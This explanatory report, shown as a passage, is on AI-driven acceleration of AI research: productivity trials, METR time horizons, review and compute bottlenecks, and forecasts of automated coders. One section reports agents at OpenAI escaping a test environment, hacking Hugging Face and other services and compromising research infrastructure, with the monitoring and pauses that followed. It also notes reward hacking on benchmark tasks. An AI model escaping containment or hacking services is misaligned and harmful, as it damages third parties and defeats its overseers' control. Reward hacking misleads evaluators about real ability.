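The gain in value should lie between the other two gains as long as people divide their time sensibly, as *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows mathematically. So the upper limits in the table apply to a fixed list of work, and a lab can exceed them if code that is quick to produce can replace some of the slower work. For example, a team that would have spent a week debating two designs for the restart tool can now build both and compare them.

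But some of the new work has little value. METR calls tasks "Cadillac tasks" if people do them only because AI has made them take so little effort. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR itself, including building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. An engineer can be 20 times faster at this kind of work without the lab getting its next model any sooner.

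### Eight steps in a row

Mistakes also slow the loop, even when each step is quite reliable. The loop has eight steps, from deciding what to build to deciding what to build next. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, it will get all eight steps right in about 66% of cycles (0.95⁸).

Checking and recovery can improve this a lot. Suppose a check catches 80% of the mistakes at each step, and the agent then gets one more try. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 98.8%, and the chance of a clean cycle rises to 91%. If the two deciding steps have no check, the chance of a clean cycle drops to 84%, and those two steps cause more than half of the failures.

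In real projects, errors are often related. An agent's misunderstanding can carry over from its code to its tests, and then checks will catch fewer mistakes than this. But if most mistakes occur in a few confusing projects, more than 66% of cycles will have no mistakes.

Even a modest error rate can create a lot of checking work for people. If a third of cycles contain a mistake and nobody knows which ones, someone has to check every cycle. People save time on checking only when the automatic checks are good enough to identify cycles they can skip.

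### Human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at one company over more than two years. The company is a mid-sized business software firm rather than an AI lab, but it gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave them a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. They met the target in the tenth month.

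Over the same period, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level. There were therefore about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
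| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company avoided a queue by accepting less human review. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't unusually likely to need a quick fix, which suggests that the reduced review didn't let more bugs through. He and colleagues caution that these measures are coarse. They would miss a defect that takes months to appear, or code that is merely hard to maintain.

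Data from a wider group of companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the analytics company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers. Faros AI found that individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Both results could be right, because a team can fix an incident without reversing the change that caused it.

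How far AI can take over code review depends on which bugs it misses. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which is a real improvement over human review alone. But the analysis covers only bugs that Anthropic's engineers had missed, so it can't show how many bugs the automated reviewer would miss that engineers catch. Anthropic would need to know that before it could safely stop using human reviewers.

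### Computing power and waiting for results

Training runs would take just as long even with better automatic review. Suppose a researcher takes four days to write the code for an experiment, the experiment runs for five days, and interpreting the results takes one more. If AI makes the coding 10 times faster, the cycle shrinks from 10 days to 6.4, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Agents make it much easier for the researcher to start other experiments while waiting, but each experiment needs its own share of the lab's GPUs.

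OpenAI calls computing power a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt to estimate its importance:

speed of AI R&D ∝ (researchers' productivity)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, researchers must become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of AI R&D. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which would by itself make R&D about 1.6 times as fast each year. The formula's exponents are a guess and could change if agents learn to get more information out of small experiments.

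AI can get more out of the available computing power by making code more efficient, but some of the easy gains have already been made. ByteDance's restart system kept one large job training productively for up to 97% of the time, so a perfect replacement could speed up a job like that by only about 3%. Agents also use computing power. At a company studied by He and colleagues, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A lab that runs its own models has to divide its chips between the agents that write experiments and the experiments themselves.

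### OpenAI's pause in summer 2026

Safety restrictions can also stop work that a lab has the people and chips to do. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, which it later restored with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring.

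The two-week pause was one of several delays. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many other workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. OpenAI said the stricter standards had required a lot of engineering and caused significant costs and delays to its research.

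Some of the slowdown continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it monitors. If both run on the same chips, the lab gets about 83% as much agent work from them as it would without monitoring. When the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

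But the restrictions didn't leave many chips idle. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required it to run in more secure environments. In the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease.

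These percentages are consistent only if Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs, in which case the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers put the chips they couldn't use for Astra to other uses, so the restrictions mostly changed what OpenAI trained rather than how much. That work was presumably less valuable to them, since they hadn't chosen it before. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

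Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also paused some of its training. The incidents suggest that this constraint could grow as agents improve, because an agent that can run more of the loop is also more dangerous when it escapes. Agents could help build better containment, which would weaken the constraint.

### METR's productivity trials

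A randomised trial is the best way to measure how much AI speeds people up, and METR ran a well-known one in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When allowed AI, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

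Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists expected a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent the time they saved, and more, on prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects were unusually hard for AI to help with, because they averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers already knew them very well.

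This result is now mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do most of what agents do at labs in late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is more useful today, because labs still rely on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

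In February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that these figures were unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment had become hard to run:

- Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI 2 hours but take them 20.
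- Some were less likely to finish tasks on which the researchers had ruled out AI. One didn't finish any.
- Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to say how long a task had taken.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the refusals worse.

The first two problems remove the people and tasks that gain most from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support for this. The reanalysis found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Tasks that developers held back because of AI would presumably have shown an even larger speedup.

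METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, trials with fixed tasks, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. All of these would get harder to run as AI improves, because participants would give up more by working without it.

### Later estimates

METR (2026) also tried to estimate time savings from records of ordinary work, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the same results, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another, who typically had more than two agents running at once.

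METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on the real gain. The sessions include only work that people chose to give to Claude, some of which they wouldn't otherwise have done. In most of the cases METR checked, the AI judge's time estimates were also longer than people's estimates.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Those who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The engineers already had other AI tools, so this is only the gain from adding agents. Another study, by He and colleagues, put the gain from AI at one company at about 1.5 times by April 2026, smaller than the doubling in the raw figures. They can't rule out that developers' choices about when to adopt AI affected this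 estimate. The gain was much larger in newer codebases than in older ones, where it was small and statistically uncertain.

Kwa applies the square-root formula to Anthropic, where merged code has risen eightfold. If researchers there used to spend half their time coding, the formula gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research per person. This number hardly changes if he assumes that code is a better or worse substitute for other work. He lowers it to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and some of the code is barely useful.

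Under the R&D formula, productivity gains of 2.8 times would make Anthropic's AI R&D about 1.8 times as fast overall. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress. It is also close to METR's later finding that scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, although the two estimates measure different things.

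### Why the measures disagree

Differences in what people measure can explain much of the disagreement. METR's analysis of Claude Code sessions gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude for four hours and spends four hours in meetings. The coding goes four times as fast as it would without AI, and the meetings take as long as ever. Suppose the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, and that Claude uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. The same day then gives four different answers:

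| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4 × 2 | 8 times |
| Speed on coding tasks | 4 | 4 times |
| Speed on everything done today | (4 × 4 + 4) / 8 | 2.5 times |
| Speed on the work of a day before AI | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) | 1.6 times |

So Anthropic could measure eight times as much code while its staff estimated four times as much output and its models improved less than twice as fast, without anyone being wrong. The researcher in the example might honestly report any of the last three figures, depending on how they read the question.

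People also misjudge their own productivity, as METR's first trial showed. One possible reason is that AI makes work feel easier, and people mistake this for working faster. In METR's May 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because they know about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

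Trials avoid both problems by fixing the tasks in advance and timing them, but they have come to exclude the work that AI speeds up most. They also measure one task at a time, so they would miss most of the benefit of running several agents at once. METR's second trial is therefore best treated as a lower estimate, and lines of code as a very high one. For researchers at a leading lab in mid-2026, Kwa's figure of 2.5 times is a reasonable middle estimate, but the true value could easily have been anywhere from 1.5 to 4.

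### Does choosing the direction matter most?

A common objection to all these figures is that they measure the less important part of the job. AI now does much of the engineering, but if people still choose which problems to work on, and AI progress depends mainly on that choice, faster engineering may not help much.

Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress between them is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is now good at that kind of work. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good taste, people could spend most of their time on the small fraction of work that sets the direction, and each could direct far more work than before.

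Amdahl's law supports this argument up to a point. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and AI makes everything else almost instant, the whole could run up to 20 times faster. But people also have to judge which results to trust, and Anthropic says its people now have more ideas than they can pursue. If these judgements take 30% of the work, the limit drops to about 3.3 times.

The time a decision takes is also a poor measure of how much depends on it. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said choosing hypotheses took little time but was vital. Suppose a team runs 10 experiments a month, and its researchers choose well enough that one in five leads to an improvement, for a total of 2 a month. Agents with worse taste might succeed only once in 15 experiments, but if they can run 100 a month, they will find almost 7 improvements. If the lab has enough computing power for only 10,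 they will find fewer than one.

Anthropic's reply is therefore strongest for small experiments, where agents can make up for poor choices by running more experiments, and weakest for full-scale training runs. A lab can afford only a few full-scale runs, so it has good reason to keep people choosing them long after agents have taken over the engineering.

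## When do forecasters expect the whole loop to be automated, and how do they reach their dates?

Forecasters usually take a measure, such as the length of tasks that AI can finish, and extend its trend to the level they think full automation would require. Many start from METR's measurements of this length, called time horizons. Forecasters disagree about which trend to use, whether it will continue and what level would be enough.

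### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains how it measures time horizons. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of their successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, it counts as a 4-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and people check any suspicious successes for reward hacking. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

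For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, the 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives 3 to 4 hours for the 80% one. If we take 16 and 4 hours, the curve through those two points has a simple formula, where *t* is the length of the task in hours:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/16)

| Length of task | Predicted chance of success |
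|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 29% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9% |

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph therefore shows little about reliability. Extrapolating with the formula gives a 99% time horizon of only about 10 minutes, which illustrates his point. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

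Retrying failed tasks helps less than a model's average success rate suggests. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if it had that chance on every task.

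The Mythos Preview estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. Reward hacking also makes the estimate less reliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

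### How fast time horizons are growing

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but they implied faster recent growth. According to Metavert, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months (confidence interval 104 to 158 days). At that rate, time horizons grow about sevenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate.

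The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace even higher, at about 10 times a year, but predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of labs' computing budgets. So far it hasn't slowed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

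However, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. This matters less for today's models, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises at a fairly steady rate with each doubling of human time.

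### Extending the trend to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a working month takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that point comes 13.5 months after March 2026, in spring 2027. If each takes seven months, it comes in early 2028. The table adds other starting points and targets, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

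| Starting point | Target | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | One month | 4 months | Spring 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | One month | 7 months | Early 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | One month | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | One month | 4 months | Early 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | One year | 3.6 months | Spring 2028 |

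If time horizons double every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by only about eight months, because the 80% time horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one and needs two doublings to reach the same length. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 unlikely, but extrapolating from a four-month doubling time now gives a date around then.

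But none of these dates is for automating the whole loop. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose completion times set each task's length were new to it. METR therefore compares a 2-hour task to 2 hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and an engineer who already knows the codebase could be much faster. If that engineer were ten times as fast, a month-long task would take them about two days.

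The forecast date depends as much on the kind of work as on the trend. Greenblatt estimates that time horizons are 20 times longer on easily checked tasks, a gap of 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the recent pace. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A gap of two orders of magnitude would mean a delay of more than two years at that pace, even if every kind of work improved equally fast.

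METR's November update also tested models on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labs design evaluations all the time, so the first result is fairly direct evidence that one of the later subtasks still needs people. Time horizons don't measure how well models choose projects, since even a year-long task begins after somebody has decided it is worth doing.

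### Much shorter time horizons inside the labs

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their employees' tasks, he finds a time horizon at 80% success of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for failures caused by faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

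Part of this gap comes from the difference between a freelancer's time and an expert's, which Naam says could be as much as tenfold. A tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI. The 80% time horizon is also a fragile measure of real work. If agents failed one short task in five because the request was unclear, their 80% time horizon would be close to zero, even if they could finish very long tasks when they understood the request. But clarifying requests is part of the engineering loop, so these failures count against full automation even if they reveal little about coding skill.

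A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months, which wouldn't change the forecasts much. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, a date based on METR's trend could be wrong by many years. But employees tend to give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress, and four months is a short period from which to infer a trend.

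### How the AI Futures Model dates the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project uses a more elaborate model to date the Automated Coder, its milestone for a lab that needs coding AI more than human engineers. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. The original version, from around the end of 2025, worked roughly like this:

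1. A forecaster guesses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. Recent data show how quickly time horizons grow as effective compute rises. The forecaster also decides whether later doublings will come more easily than earlier ones.
3. The model works out how much effective compute the required time horizon corresponds to.
4. It projects effective compute using trends in chips, human researchers and AI's own contribution to research, and finds the date on which it reaches that amount.

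In April 2026, the forecasters made big changes to the first two inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons also included the rapid growth of Claude Code's revenue and, to a lesser extent, the confidence of some researchers at AI companies.

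A steady trend alone would give a somewhat later date than Kokotajlo's. Going from Mythos Preview's 4 hours to a year of work at 80% success takes about nine doublings. At four months each, they would take three years, until spring 2029. The model can produce an earlier date because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and later doublings may take less effective compute.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged two serious problems with this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted strong disagreement about how much the trend will accelerate, which greatly affects the date. In August they added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

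Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the simplest version of this method:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, according to the AI Futures Project. This gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. The result depends a lot on the inputs:

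| Assumptions | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's typical value | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | Late 2027 |
| Current uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |

The surveys behind the faster doubling time aren't very comparable. The earlier one gave a median of 1.25 among 30 of Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users, and the later one gave a geometric mean of 4 in a different group. Kokotajlo argues that even if employees exaggerate, the growth is real unless they now exaggerate much more than before. He still chose a slower doubling time, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

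In the revenue method, forecasters estimate how the leading AI company's revenue rises with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. They then guess how much a company would earn when it first reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, so this is the least direct of the three methods.

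All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift estimates.

Their medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. The model gave Brendan Halstead, the third author, a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, leaving a one-in-five chance that it takes more than eight years. The AI Futures Project expects growth in chips and research staff to slow in later years, so progress would also slow if AI hasn't reached the milestone by then.

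### The November 2026 revision

The forecasts changed sharply after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, which was the most aggressive.

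Under the R&D formula that Kwa used, with computing power held constant, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold (1.7^(1/0.55) ≈ 2.6). Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is close to that, at 2.5.

The new forecasts mainly concern a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. AI research requires a lot of coding, so they presumably expect the Automated Coder by then too.

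They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of how much of its work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

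The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes from the few runs that match an observation to which the model had given a very low probability. Those runs may be the ones that happened to be right, but the model may also be wrong in some more basic way. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model gave later dates.

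The other methods have problems too. In August, Anthropic's index found no work at its highest level of automation, where AI works without people, so there is no trend yet for that level. Employees' reports of their own productivity are unreliable. Most of the forecasts depend on METR's heavily redacted report.

It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Training compute doesn't seem to be the cause, but Anthropic could have hired more people or run more experiments. If AI caused only half of a twofold speedup, AI alone would have sped up progress by about 1.4 times (√2), which would probably mean later forecast dates.

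In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Forecasts for different milestones

Many published dates refer to different achievements. In January 2026, Amodei said AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish within 6 to 12 months. In his interview with Patel a month later, he gave one to two years for end-to-end coding. OpenAI has a more ambitious goal of building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is making "strong progress" towards it.

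In spring 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's report gave him a reason to expect full automation sooner.

The table puts these forecasts roughly in order of how much the milestone requires.

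| Milestone | Forecaster | When made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does software engineering end to end | Amodei | February 2026 | Within one to two years |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Median of mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | Halstead | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 |
| AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | OpenAI | Repeated in 2026 | Goal of March 2028 |
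| Full automation of AI R&D | Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Zvi | November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Companies need nobody with software engineering expertise | Erdil and colleagues | 2025 | No date, but possibly after much other office work |

Some of these forecasts are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Amodei could be right that AI will do today's engineering tasks by early 2028, and Erdil and colleagues could be right that companies will still need people who understand software long after that. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was still about a decade away. His forecast also covers far more than coding, and he made it before the big improvements in agents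 in 2026.

Other differences are real disagreements about speed. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, data and milestone, but their medians were still two years apart. Zvi and the AI Futures Project disagree about the Superhuman AI Researcher even though both start from METR's report. Naam disagrees with them mainly about evidence, as he thinks success rates on employees' real tasks should count for more than benchmark trends.

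The dates also depend on whether labs try to go as fast as possible, as the AI Futures Project assumes they do. Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing the most advanced models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed the idea. If labs did slow down, automating the whole loop could take much longer, even if the AI Futures Project is right about the technology.

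### How earlier forecasts have done

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding at a leading lab and then research. Not all its co-authors expected AI to advance that fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, says Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Others had later medians, so the post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

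By METR's measure, AI coding has improved more slowly than in the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario had AI in late 2026 completing tasks that take people months, whereas METR's latest estimate is about a week. Going from one week to two months takes about three doublings, so public models are roughly a year behind at the current pace. Labs' unreleased models may be somewhat closer.

The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario more broadly. In an early assessment, it scored progress at 65% of the predicted pace. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that this score mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

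In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall score for the AI 2027 scenario to between 70% and 90%. It considered the early-2026 section, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate, but thought the mid-2026 section was wrong about China consolidating its AI projects. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. In November, the group concluded that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

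It's hard to see how AI's effect on research could go from far behind schedule to five months ahead so quickly. Uplift may have risen that fast, since Anthropic's newest internal models are much more capable. But the earlier score relied on the forecasters' own estimates of uplift, and the later one on METR's estimate of how quickly models are improving. At least one of these estimates could easily be wrong.

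Forecasts of benchmark results have recently been too cautious. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March, she considered this much too conservative because METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is near the top of her range.

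The labs' own predictions have a mixed record. Amodei's prediction about 90% of code came true late, and only under some definitions. The 12 months in his January remark are nearly over, and although agents do far more of the work than they did then, people at Anthropic still set the goals and supervise. Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms leading experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called it unlikely to come true and said it would have been better if Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

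On the other hand, outside forecasters may have been too quick to dismiss labs' claims about their own progress. Zvi argues that METR's finding mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying, and that people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so months earlier.

The forecasts have also changed often. In about two and a half years, Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to 2028, then to late 2029, back to mid-2028 and then to 2027. These medians refer to slightly different milestones, but the last change is still large because the 2027 date is for the harder milestone. One report was the biggest reason for that change, and another report, or a few months of slower improvement in Anthropic's models, could push the date later again.
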